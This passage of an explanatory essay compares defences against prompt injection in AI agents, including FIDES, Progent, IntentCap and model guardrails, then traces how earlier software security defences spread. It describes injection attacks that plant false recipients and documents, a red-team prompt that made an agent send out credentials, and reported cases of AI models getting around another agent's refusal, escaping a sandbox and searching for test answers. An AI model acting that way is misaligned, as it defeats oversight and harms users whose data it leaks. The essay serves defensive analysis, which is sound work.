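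Labels only offer protection when a policy uses them. Costa and colleagues suggest a rule that the decision to send a message and the recipient's address must both come from trusted sources, while the message itself may draw on untrusted text. This rule blocks the false address, but it would also block Bob's real address if the agent had taken it from the body of the email. The agent would need to get the address from a trusted source, such as the user's address book or possibly the email's sender field, which mail servers can authenticate.

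For their experiments, the researchers gave the email tool a more permissive rule, which allows an email if every recipient may read the contents and the message contains no untrusted link. If that check fails, the rule still allows the email as long as the planner's context was trusted when it decided to send, on the reasoning that such a decision is probably what the user intended. But this second check ignores where the address came from. In Bob's task, the planner can decide to send the document without reading the email, so the context stays trusted and the stranger's address would pass. Whether the same labels stop the attack can therefore depend on one line of the policy.

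### Progent: a rule for each tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, leave the agent's reasoning alone and check only its tool calls. A Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids it under stated conditions on its arguments, and gives a fallback for calls that the rule blocks. In Progent's grammar, a rule for sending Bob's document could read as follows (the address and file name are invented):

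```
allow send_email
  when { to == "bob@example.com", attachment == "plan.pdf" },
  fallback return "Send only plan.pdf, and only to Bob."
```

Progent checks rules that forbid a call before rules that allow it, and blocks any call that no rule allows. All three of the stranger's attacks fail under these checks.

Nobody could have written the rule when the user made the request, because the title was still inside the email. Progent has a language model write the first policy from the request and the list of tools, before the agent reads anything untrusted. That policy might allow only a search for Bob's emails. After the search, the model proposes a new policy that lets the agent fetch the document and send it. By then the model has read the email, so text hidden in it could influence the new policy.

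Progent limits this risk with an SMT solver, a program that can decide whether a logical formula can be true. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, Progent applies a new policy *P*′ automatically only when *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), meaning that the new policy allows no call the old one didn't. Any other change needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore shrink but not grow, a guarantee that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

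In Bob's task, adding either Bob's address or the stranger's as a recipient is an expansion. Progent doesn't record where the address came from, so the outcome depends on the approver. A person might notice that the address looks wrong. An organisation can also set Progent to refuse every expansion, but then the agent can't finish the task. Setting it to accept every expansion gives up the guarantee. If the first policy already allowed email to any address, the stranger's address wouldn't need approval.

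Organisations can add fixed rules that the model's policies cannot override, such as a ban on emailing attachments outside the company. As with any policy gate, though, someone has to get the rules right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that people make mistakes when writing policies by hand, and that hostile text in a tool's results may lead Progent's update mechanism to loosen the limits. The approval step guards against such loosening only if the approver is careful.

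Progent's main advantage is that it fits between an existing agent and its tools. Narisetty and colleagues classify it as a retrofit, whereas the dual-model pattern, CaMeL and FIDES all require developers to rebuild or replace part of the agent. For a company that already uses agents, avoiding that work may matter more than tracking the source of every value.

The next table shows how each design would handle the stranger's attacks. The outcomes follow from the published rules, not from experiments, assuming the software has no bugs.

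| Design | Extra action | False address | False document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-model pattern | Stopped | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| CaMeL, with a policy on recipients and readers | Stopped | Stopped unless the user approves | Stopped |
| FIDES, with trusted recipients and a check on readers | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| FIDES, with the email rule from the experiments | Stopped | Succeeds | Succeeds |
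| Progent, starting with permission only to search | Stopped unless someone approves | Stopped unless someone approves | Stopped unless someone approves |

### Six patterns and what they give up

A developer with a narrower task may not need a system as elaborate as CaMeL. In June 2025 Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, from universities and companies including IBM and Google, published six design patterns for limited agents. Each pattern makes an agent less flexible but more resistant to injection.

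| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests that the developers didn't foresee, and any use of the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Changes of plan; attackers can still alter the contents of a call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no, and a later step combines the answers | Tasks that don't divide neatly by document |
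| Dual model | A model with tools directs a model without tools, as in Willison's design | Direct access to what the untrusted text says; extracted values can still be false |
| Code then execute | The model writes a whole program in advance, as in CaMeL | Steps that nobody can plan before seeing the data; attackers can still alter message text |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt after the model has turned it into a query | Details of the request that the query leaves out |

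Unlike the others, context minimisation guards against attacks by the user. In the catalogue's example, a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database search, then removes the request from its context before replying, so the persuasive text can't influence the reply.

Fixing a plan in advance helps only if the planned actions are harmless. The catalogue gives the example of an assistant that commits to using one command to find files and another to move them. Hidden text in a file could still make it find sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive. Map-reduce offers better protection here because a separate model reads each file and can answer only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause its own misclassification but can't affect how the agent treats the others.

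For an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that the choice and order of actions should very rarely depend on untrusted data, so planning in advance would have little downside. They still worry about the content of the messages. A hidden instruction could make the assistant look up confidential information and encode it in a reply with invisible characters, so a user who approved the email might not see anything wrong. They recommend sandboxes and user confirmation as good practice for every agent, but don't count them among their six patterns.

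### Giving every field an owner

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) proposes IntentCap, a more recent design that focuses on the weakness the false address exposes. In IntentCap, each field of an action may take its value from only one kind of source. The user's request supplies the goal, the destinations and any approvals. Workflow instructions supply the procedure, and a tool's description defines how the agent may call it. Documents and tool results supply ordinary content.

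In IntentCap, a language model proposes a short-lived permission for each action, and ordinary code decides whether to accept it. The code rejects the action if it can't find the proposed destination in the user's request. In Bob's task, the user would have to supply the address or select Bob as a recipient. Bob's email could supply the text of the message but never the address. The document's title is a harder case because the user has left that choice to the email, which IntentCap permits only if the user has authorised it.

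The same rule can also prevent accidents. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that extracts tables from PDF files and then reports an issue in a software repository. The agent might mistake a table heading for the repository's name and post the report in the wrong place. A list of banned destinations wouldn't necessarily prevent this, but a rule that PDF text can never name a repository would.

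The evidence for IntentCap is still preliminary. When its checker treated all four sources as a single trusted one, it accepted 94% of the events it should have refused, which suggests that its protection depends mostly on keeping the sources apart. But the evaluation replayed events from existing tests instead of attacking a running agent, and the paper leaves adaptive attacks and measurements of delay to future work.

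### When the email has to choose the action

Isolation suits Bob's task because the user has already decided what should happen, and the email only supplies details. But if the user says, "Do whatever Bob asks in his last email," the actions have to come from Bob's text, so a system that prevents untrusted text from determining actions also blocks the task. Software can't identify Bob's genuine request by its wording, because the stranger can write an equally ordinary sentence. The main reason for putting limits outside the model is that no grammar separates orders from information, but this also restricts what those limits can do. Narisetty and colleagues, who favour isolation, call tasks of this kind the deepest open problem they identify.

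Costa and colleagues found that in about a fifth of the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for agents, the agent must see some data before it can know which steps to take. The share was 5% for office tasks and 10% for travel tasks, but more than 40% for tasks that involved banking or the messaging service Slack. The benchmark's creators invented these tasks, so the share in real use could be quite different. In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks most of the resulting actions, as its designers intended.

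The most technical reply is to let untrusted text determine only a very small decision. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to true or false. The planner sees that answer and, if it is true, has the quarantined model put the meeting's details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. An attacker could still plant a false meeting, but a true-or-false answer leaves almost no room for instructions to the planner. The answer could also be a choice from a short list, such as scheduling a meeting, forwarding the email or sending an out-of-office reply. This works well when a developer can list the reasonable actions in advance. Willison allowed this exception in 2023.

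David C recommends another approach, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. An agent acting on Bob's email could then fetch any document Bob is already allowed to see, but not the payroll file. This seems a sensible rule for colleagues who share a system, and it doesn't require anyone to predict what Bob will ask for. It is harder to apply to an email that contains a stranger's message. The software would have to recognise that the text has two authors and use the stranger's permissions, which are probably none.

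The remaining option is to ask the user, as CaMeL does when it can't trust an address. Willison doubted in 2023 that this would work, because people use assistants to avoid tedious tasks and would soon click "OK" without reading. Approval requests are more useful if they are rare and specific. A person can judge "Send plan.pdf to this new address?" more easily than a general request for permission to continue.

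All of these replies depend on the software correctly identifying which text is untrusted. Narisetty and colleagues think this will fail in real deployments. Most systems trust the user's request, even though the user may have pasted an attacker's text into it, and the deployed form of FIDES also trusts unlabeled data. Isolation also does little about harm that involves no tool call, such as the misleading summary in Barracuda's invoice example, although FIDES can mark a summary as untrusted.

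Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept much of the objection. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models, and they suggest asking which useful agents developers can build safely today. This concession matters little to a company whose agent handles returns or sorts invoices, because the company can list what the agent needs to do. It matters much more for an assistant that people expect to run their inbox, which is useful partly because it can decide what to do about messages nobody anticipated.

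## The case for guardrails with isolation as one layer

A guardrail uses a model to check whether each piece of text or proposed action looks wrong. Because it needs no list of permitted actions, it suits even an assistant that runs someone's inbox. Supporters accept that the model will sometimes make mistakes, but they argue that these are now rare enough for guardrails to be the main everyday defense, with isolation limiting the damage when they fail.

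### How the main guardrails work

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source. The developer usually ranks above the user, and the user above anything a tool returns. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains an instruction to email the user's contacts. In fine-tuning, developers show the model many such conflicts with the right response, which here is to summarize the page without sending the email. In reinforcement learning, the model tries its own responses and earns a reward for obeying the higher-ranked source. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a guide from an industry body of AI developers, lists both methods among those in use.

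This ranking depends on each instruction arriving under the right label. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, one of the company's most capable models, describes a case from internal use. Fable 5.1 asked a second agent to review a code change, and the second agent refused because the request came from another agent and not from the user. Fable 5.1 then started a new agent, reasoning that it might treat the request as the user's if it arrived as the opening prompt. Anthropic found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

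In adversarial training, developers attack their own model, train it to resist the attacks that work, and then attack it again. People can write the attacks, or another model can generate them in bulk. The method teaches a model to resist attacks like those its trainers found, so its value depends on how inventive the trainers were. The Frontier Model Forum thinks large-scale adversarial training will require better automated attackers.

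Classifiers are separate models that look for signs of an attack. Some read the agent's input, some read its output, and others read its activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. Anthropic runs detectors it calls prompt injection probes on the results of tool calls before the agent acts on them. *How we contain Claude across products* (Anthropic, May 2026) explains that the company inspects results live, despite the delay, because once hidden text has caused an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised call. The inspecting model can be small and fast, since it doesn't have to do the agent's work.

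Other models review proposed actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier blocks commands that look dangerous, so that users face fewer approval requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier catches about 83% of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If an agent proposed 10,000 harmless commands and ten overeager ones, the classifier would block about 40 harmless commands and about eight overeager ones, and let about two overeager ones run. The 83% figure covers cases where the agent itself overreached, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier would stop an attacker.

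### What guardrails offer that fixed limits don't

Guardrails are easy to add. A company whose agent runs on a commercial model can get a better-trained model by switching to the next version, and its supplier can add classifiers. Neither change requires the company to rebuild the agent, as CaMeL and FIDES do, or to check policies, as Progent does.

Guardrails also suit tasks that nobody can plan in advance. Data-flow isolation blocks the request "Do whatever Bob asks in his last email," but a well-trained model can estimate what Bob is likely to want. A request for meeting notes is plausible, while an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger is not. These estimates are least reliable when an attacker's request is also plausible, such as a false change of address. Even so, many users will prefer a defence that sometimes fails to one that prevents the task. The Frontier Model Forum makes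 the same argument more cautiously, saying that fixed controls alone may not strike the desired balance between security and usefulness.

Guardrails can also help prevent harm that involves no attacker. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Its engineers observe that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. A reviewing model can flag an unfamiliar action even when no written rule covers it, which a policy gate can't do.

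Finally, guardrails can act on misleading text, such as the false summary in Barracuda's invoice example, which isolation does little to prevent. A classifier that checks input before the assistant reads it could catch the hidden text, but there is little published evidence of how much this helps. The main public benchmark of such attacks tests for stolen or destroyed data, compromised systems and unintended payments, so a guardrail could do well on it and still let through a false summary.

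### Measured success rates

Results from the past year give good support to the claim that guardrails improve with each model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to test them. Against Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, and an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. By May 2026, Anthropic was reporting rates for Opus 4.7 of about 0.1% on one attempt and 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Those figures also came from a Gray Swan benchmark. The two sets of attacks may have differed, but the fall is large.

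Agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard have also become harder to attack. VentureBeat reports that attackers given 200 attempts at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a similar test of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that attacks succeeded on only two of 14 tasks, with 200 attempts at each.

The benchmark that now allows the widest comparison comes from a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who work at Gray Swan, several AI companies and the British and American government testing institutes. Contestants tried to hijack leading models, and Gray Swan kept 1,804 attacks that worked on many of them. Against these, Fable 5.1 failed 0.1% of the time on one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15. Anthropic reports that the strongest model from another company failed 9.2% of the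 time within 15 attempts, and that most failed between 24% and 53% of the time. The protection a company gets from guardrails therefore depends heavily on which supplier it chooses.

OpenAI publishes a different measure. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of those hidden in outside content. The second rate matters more for agents, and nearly three in every hundred of these hidden attacks succeeded.

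The best result for combined guardrails comes from web browsing. Anthropic made ten attack attempts in each of 110 browser scenarios. When Fable 5.1 had no safeguards, at least one attempt succeeded in 10 of the 110 scenarios. With probes and the action reviewer running, none succeeded. This is encouraging, but a defence that failed in 2.7% of scenarios would still have about a 5% chance of showing no failures in 110. The attackers had also developed their attacks against the older Opus 4.7, so they could not adapt them to the combination tested here.

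### One attempt and a hundred attempts

If every attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 100, this gives 9.5%. The measured figure for Opus 4.7 was lower, at 5 to 6%, which is surprising at first because an adaptive attacker learns from failure and should do better than the formula predicts.

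Rounding could account for the difference. A true rate of 0.055% on one attempt would round to 0.1%, and at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed 5.4% of the time. Alternatively, the successes may cluster in a few vulnerable tasks. If 94% of tasks were immune and each attempt on the other 6% had a 2% chance of success, the average success rate on one attempt would be 0.12%, and at least one of 100 attempts would succeed on about 5.2% of tasks.

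These possibilities fit the published figures about equally well but have very different consequences. With 1,000 attempts, the attacker would succeed 42% of the time if rounding were the explanation, but could never succeed more than 6% of the time under clustering. We can't tell from the figures for Opus 4.7 which is closer to the truth.

Other tests suggest that successful attacks often cluster on certain tasks. If each attempt against Opus 4.5 had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would have been 99%, but the measured figure was 63%. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, 2.05% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded with probes on. If those attempts had been independent, the attacker would have broken about 39 of the 40 tasks with 200 attempts at each, but it broke only 18. Clustering means that most tasks are safer than average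 and a few are much more dangerous, and a company can't easily tell which kind of task its own agent performs.

It is also unclear how many attempts a real attacker gets. Anthropic argues that repeated attempts increase the risk of detection, which is true of an attacker who keeps targeting the same company. But Anthropic's own example of prompt injection is a single email sent to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, on average one of the thousand agents would obey the email, whether or not the attempts are independent. That may be enough for an attacker who doesn't care who the victim is.

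### Stronger attackers

Most published guardrails that did well on fixed tests have failed against adaptive attacks, and Anthropic cites this research when it warns that fixed tests can give a false sense of security. Its own results for Opus 5 are an example. When the model came out, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts. By September, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the rate was 4.8%. Anthropic had also changed how it routed some requests, so the new attacks may not explain the whole rise.

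Comparing two versions of an automated attacker is more revealing. Gray Swan's tool, Shade, learns from its failures and makes 200 attempts at each of 40 coding tasks. Gray Swan then built a stronger version by training it longer on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when each model reasoned in text before acting.

| Model | Original attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on |
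|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 went from resisting about 97% of attack attempts to about 9% on the same tasks. A low attack success rate therefore applies only to a particular model facing a particular attacker, and it can rise quickly if the attacker improves.

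Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same tasks it would face. Most real attackers know much less about their target, but anyone can buy a widely sold agent and practise on it in private. The test is therefore more realistic for popular products than for a company's internal tools.

The table is also mixed evidence for the claim that newer models are safer. Sonnet 5, a less capable model than Fable 5.1, did better in two of the three columns. Anthropic attributes this mostly to another guardrail. When a classifier flags a Fable 5.1 request as possible hacking, the system sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and all of the stronger attacker's successes came through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This is impressive, but the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous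 requests and left Fable 5.1 with easier ones. Either way, customers get the whole system, including the older model.

Adding guardrails helps, but by an unpredictable amount. Probes prevented about 78% of the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 but only about 19% against Sonnet 5. One possible reason for the difference is that text subtle enough to get past a cautious model also tends to evade a detector. If so, multiplying the failure rates of two guardrails, which assumes they fail independently, overstates the safety of the combination.

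Most of these numbers come from Anthropic, which sells the models being evaluated, although Gray Swan ran many of the tests. They are also slightly out of date, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a newer version in November. But the company has also published results that make its products look bad, so its favourable results are easier to believe.

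### An attack that the user pastes in

Guardrails that rank instructions by source give the user a high rank, so an attacker can avoid much of the defence by getting the user to deliver the instructions. In February 2026 a member of Anthropic's red team, whose job is to attack the company's own systems, emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt read like routine setup work, but one step was to read a file of cloud-computing credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Across 25 runs of the same prompt, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

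Anthropic explains that its classifiers had nothing unusual to catch, because the instruction came from the user. Its engineers add that a human contractor given the same script would have done likewise. The 24 successes measure how reliably one attack worked, so they don't mean that 96% of such attacks would succeed. Still, a defence that fails almost every time against a plausible email has a serious gap.

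The exercise is also a problem for forms of isolation that treat the user's request as trusted, such as CaMeL, FIDES and IntentCap. Anthropic concludes that only containment would have stopped the attack, either by keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach or by blocking the outgoing connection. A policy gate with a fixed rule against sending credentials out might also have stopped it, provided the gate could detect them in encoded form.

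### The position that AI companies take

The companies that build guardrails don't claim that guardrails are enough. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder reported. Anthropic writes that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective", and the Frontier Model Forum advises developers not to rely on detection alone. All three therefore recommend something beyond a better model for agents.

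Anthropic distinguishes how likely a failure is from how much damage it can do. Better training and classifiers have steadily reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as companies give agents more access. Its engineers advise developers to design containment first, then use guardrails to steer what the agent does inside it. Like David C, Anthropic relies on limits outside the model to hold when guardrails fail. Containment can also fail, in which case guardrails may still stop the attack.

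Some useful agents are hard to contain without removing abilities they need. The Frontier Model Forum repeats a common warning about agents that can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the simplest kind of data theft. An email agent, for example, could read only messages from trusted senders, see only part of the inbox or write only to approved addresses. But each restriction removes part of what people want from an assistant that runs their inbox.

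For such an agent, Anthropic accepts that guardrails must "pick up the slack" where containment isn't available. It also argues that people give up more by not using agents as the agents become more capable, which favours adoption as long as developers can make the products safe. David C would sooner conclude that some of these jobs don't suit a language model. Anthropic earns money when customers give agents more to do, so it has an interest in the more permissive answer, but its customers also lose out when an agent can't do the job they bought it for.

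## How long earlier safer designs took to spread

The history of seven earlier defences offers a rough test of whether drawbacks or weak incentives delayed adoption. For each defence, the adoption lag is the time from the first working public version to the first mainstream product that enabled it by default.

### Seven defences and their dates

For the four exploit mitigations, the table uses Windows as the mainstream product because it dominated desktop computing at the time. Smaller systems often adopted these mitigations sooner. OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, turned on canaries and non-executable data in May 2003. The dates in the last column are approximate.

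| Defence | First working public version | On by default in a mainstream product | Lag | Near-universal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canary | StackGuard, January 1998 | Windows Server 2003, April 2003 | 5 years | About 2010 |
| Non-executable data | Solar Designer's Linux patch, 1997 | Windows XP Service Pack 2, August 2004 | 7 years | About 2010 |
| Address randomisation | PaX patch for Linux, July 2001 | Windows Vista, January 2007 | 5½ years | About 2012 for libraries, later for main programs |
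| Control-flow integrity | Research prototype, November 2005 | Windows 8.1 update, November 2014 | 9 years | Not reached |
| Browser sandboxing | Janus, July 1996 | Chrome, September 2008 | 12 years | About 2017 |
| Parameterised queries | ODBC database interface, 1992 | Hibernate, about 2002 | About 10 years | Not reached |
| Rust in systems code | Rust 1.0, May 2015 | Firefox 48, August 2016 | 1 year | Not reached |

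The median lag is seven years, but several of these figures depend heavily on the starting point. Erlingsson and the other inventors of control-flow integrity described a working prototype in 2005, but it relied on a tool that Microsoft kept in-house. In April 2014, the GCC compiler added a partial version that ordinary programmers could use, only seven months before Microsoft added its own to Windows. Janus confined the helper programs that a browser opened, not the browser itself. If we counted only sandboxes that confine the browser itself, there would be no lag for Chrome, whose sandbox was on from its first public release.

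A safer design can be on by default and still cover very little. Windows XP Service Pack 2 normally enforced non-executable data only for Windows's own components, and Vista randomised a program's location in memory only if its developer had opted in. Firefox 48's only Rust code was a component that read video files. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had also paid for much of Rust's development, so the one-year lag is the time a sponsor took to use its own language.

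### Chips, compilers and add-ons

Most of the seven-year lag was spent waiting for hardware. Ordinary PC processors had no efficient way to mark a region of memory as non-executable until AMD added one in 2003 and Intel followed in 2004. Microsoft turned the defence on within about a year and a half of AMD's first such chip. Chip makers might have moved sooner, though, if customers had asked for the feature.

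Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert observe in *On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations* that Nvidia's graphics processors still lack basic memory protections that have been standard on ordinary processors for over two decades. These protections already existed, so their absence suggests that vendors don't adopt a defence simply because engineers have worked it out. The protections may have seemed less urgent for graphics processors because attackers have had fewer ways to reach code on them.

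Address randomisation is a cleaner test, because the slowdown it caused shrank while the defence stayed the same. On 32-bit processors, randomising the main program's address slowed it by 10%, so main programs stayed at fixed addresses. Most of that slowdown disappears on 64-bit PC processors, which went on sale in 2003, because their instructions can refer to data by its distance from the current instruction. Fedora made randomised main programs its default in 2015, and Ubuntu followed in October 2016. Many people still had 32-bit machines for part of that time, but speed alone probably doesn't explain such a long delay.

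Control-flow integrity still causes compatibility problems. Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues report in *A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM's Control Flow Integrity* that Android and Windows have adopted it successfully, while Linux, Chromium and Firefox use it much less. LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, has a version that checks function types, like the one Erlingsson recommends. Old C code sometimes mixes these types harmlessly, and the check then crashes a working program. LLVM also offers seven variants of the defence, with little guidance on which to use. The defence blocked the exploits for two of the four real vulnerabilities the researchers tested, so developers might reasonably hesitate to risk crashes by using it.

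Browser sandboxing ran into compatibility problems too. A sandboxed browser has to run web pages in separate, restricted processes. Firefox's add-ons, a large part of its appeal, were written for a browser that ran everything in one process. Mozilla started splitting Firefox into separate processes in 2009, put the work aside in 2011, and shipped the result only in August 2016. By mid-2017 Firefox had a sandbox for web content on all its main desktop systems. Chrome avoided this problem because it was new in 2008 and had no existing add-ons.

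### The defence that came before the attack

Parameterised queries are the hardest case for the view that drawbacks caused the delay. Consider a website that looks up a user by pasting a name from a form into a database command:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '[text from the form]'
```

Someone who enters `' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every user. In a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately, so the database can treat it only as a value. The same input then finds nobody, because no user has that name.

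ODBC, a standard way for programs to talk to databases, supported parameterised queries in 1992, and Java's equivalent followed in 1997. Part of the reason was speed, because a database could reuse a command it had already analysed. The first well-known description of SQL injection appeared in the hacker magazine *Phrack* in December 1998, so the defence was available about six years before the attack became public knowledge. Programmers who switched had to edit old code, but writing new code this way took almost no extra work, and it sometimes ran faster.

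Many web developers still didn't use parameters, partly because PHP and MySQL, a popular pair of tools for building websites, didn't properly support them until 2004. PHP also kept its old MySQL interface, which had no parameters, until December 2015. For those eleven years, developers could use either method, and pasting text together was easier. Tools such as Hibernate, which writes database commands for the programmer, made parameters the default for their users from about 2002, but still let programmers paste text into commands by hand.

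SQL injection still ranks third on a list of the most persistent software weaknesses that Watson and colleagues cite. They also write that, across more than 100 systems, interfaces that make the safe method the only convenient one brought reported flaws of this kind close to zero, at little extra cost. Christoph Kern of Google, a coauthor of the article, has explained that such an interface accepts a command only if the programmer wrote its text into the source code. The compiler rejects anything assembled from a form field. The protection therefore works even if individual developers forget the safe method or see no benefit in using it.

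This history fits the incentive explanation fairly well, though ignorance was also a cause. Many people who built websites in 2003 had never heard of SQL injection. Better incentives might have led them to learn about it, but a tool that didn't compile unsafe code would have done so too.

### Android changed the new code first

Android is the best-documented case of a large C and C++ product moving to memory-safe languages. In 2019, memory errors caused 76% of its vulnerabilities. Around that time, its developers began writing more of their new code in memory-safe languages, at first mainly Java and Kotlin, and later also Rust. They left most of the old code alone except to fix bugs. By Android 13, released in 2022, most new code was in a memory-safe language.

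Google explained the reasoning in a September 2024 post, *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source*. Most vulnerabilities are in code that someone wrote or changed recently, because people gradually find and fix the ones in older code. If vulnerabilities survive for an average of λ years, their density in code of age *t* is

*D*(*t*) = *D*(0) × exp(−*t*/λ)

where *D*(0) is the density in new code and exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. Lifetimes observed in Android and Chromium average about 2.5 years. Five-year-old code then has exp(−2), or about 14%, of the density of new code, which makes it about 7.4 times safer. A 2022 study of open-source projects found longer lifetimes, and on its figures five-year-old code is only 3.4 times safer. That corresponds to a λ of about 4.1 years.

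The formula explains why Google didn't start with a large-scale rewrite of its old code. If a given amount of new C++ contains 100 vulnerabilities, the same amount of five-year-old C++ contains about 14 undiscovered ones. Writing the new code in Rust prevents nearly all of the 100, while rewriting the old code removes at most 14 and may introduce other bugs.

Google also simulated a product that doubles in size every six years and takes ten years to move its new code to safe languages. Even though the amount of unsafe code was still growing, the number of memory vulnerabilities fell, because the unsafe code was on average getting older.

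Android's results were better than the simulation's. Memory errors fell to 24% of vulnerabilities in 2024, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that they fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of memory vulnerabilities fell too, so the smaller share was not just due to a rise in other kinds. Google counted 223 in 2019 and projected 36 for 2024, having listed 27 by September. Combined with the percentages, these figures imply that all other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 to about 114, so Android's total fell by only about half.

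### How much of the fall was due to safe languages

The decay formula suggests that safe languages can't be the whole explanation. If Android's developers had stopped writing C and C++ completely in 2019, the formula, with a λ of 2.5 years, gives a fall from 223 vulnerabilities a year to about 30 by 2024. The projected figure was nearly as low, at 36, even though the developers hadn't stopped. Vander Stoep's data show that they added far more C++ than Rust from 2020 to 2022 and didn't add as much Rust as C++ until 2024. Google suggests that its parallel work to make the old code safer may have contributed. That work included better testing and hardened memory allocators, the parts of a system that assign memory to programs.

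There is also no version of Android that stayed with C++ to compare against. The closest substitute is the rest of the industry, where the share of vulnerabilities due to memory errors has stayed near 70%. A general trend, such as better tools for finding bugs, therefore probably doesn't explain the whole fall in Android's share. But the companies that stayed near 70% also differ from Google in money, staff and the age of their code.

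Comparing languages within Android gives more direct evidence. Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has more than 1,000 times fewer memory vulnerabilities per line than its C and C++ code. Android had about 5 million lines of Rust with one known memory vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for C and C++.

Chance is not the main problem with this rate, even though it is based on a single event. For an observed count of one, a standard 95% confidence interval for the expected count runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. Even the upper end would give only 1.1 vulnerabilities per million lines, about 900 times fewer than in C and C++.

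Differences between the two bodies of code are more worrying. The Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. If it were one year old on average and its vulnerabilities lasted as long as those in C++, people would have found about a third of them. Correcting for this would triple the Rust figure and still leave a gap of about 300-fold. The choice of what to write in Rust is harder to correct for. If teams used C++ for the drivers and media code where errors are most common, some of the difference would reflect the task and not the language. Much of the C and C++ code also dates from before modern testing tools.

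These objections could plausibly reduce the ratio to a few hundred, but they are unlikely to eliminate the difference. About 4% of Android's Rust, or some 200,000 lines, is marked as unsafe. If those lines were as error-prone as C, they would contain about 200 vulnerabilities, but people have found one so far.

That one was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image-decoding library written in a memory-safe language, and Google fixed it before release. An attacker couldn't have exploited it on a standard Android phone anyway, because Android's memory allocator uses an older exploit mitigation. It surrounds large blocks with guard pages, areas that no program may touch, so the overflow would have crashed the program.

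Adding Rust to a C or C++ program can also make it less secure. Jacobs and colleagues describe research in which rewriting part of such a program in Rust weakened its control-flow integrity, a defence that checks the addresses a program jumps to. An error in the remaining C code could overwrite a stored address, which the Rust code then used without the check. Companies that follow Android's gradual approach will have mixed programs for many years, so they can't drop the older defences or assume that they still work.

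Android's timetable gives a benchmark for fast adoption. Rust 1.0 came out in 2015, and Google announced support for Rust in Android's own code in 2021. Net additions of Rust overtook those of C++ only in 2025. The first Android kernel with a production driver in Rust is also recent. Google is rich and wanted the change, and it reports that Rust also brought faster reviews and fewer reverted changes. Ten years may be close to the fastest that human programmers can make such a change in a large existing product.

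### How AI is changing the pace

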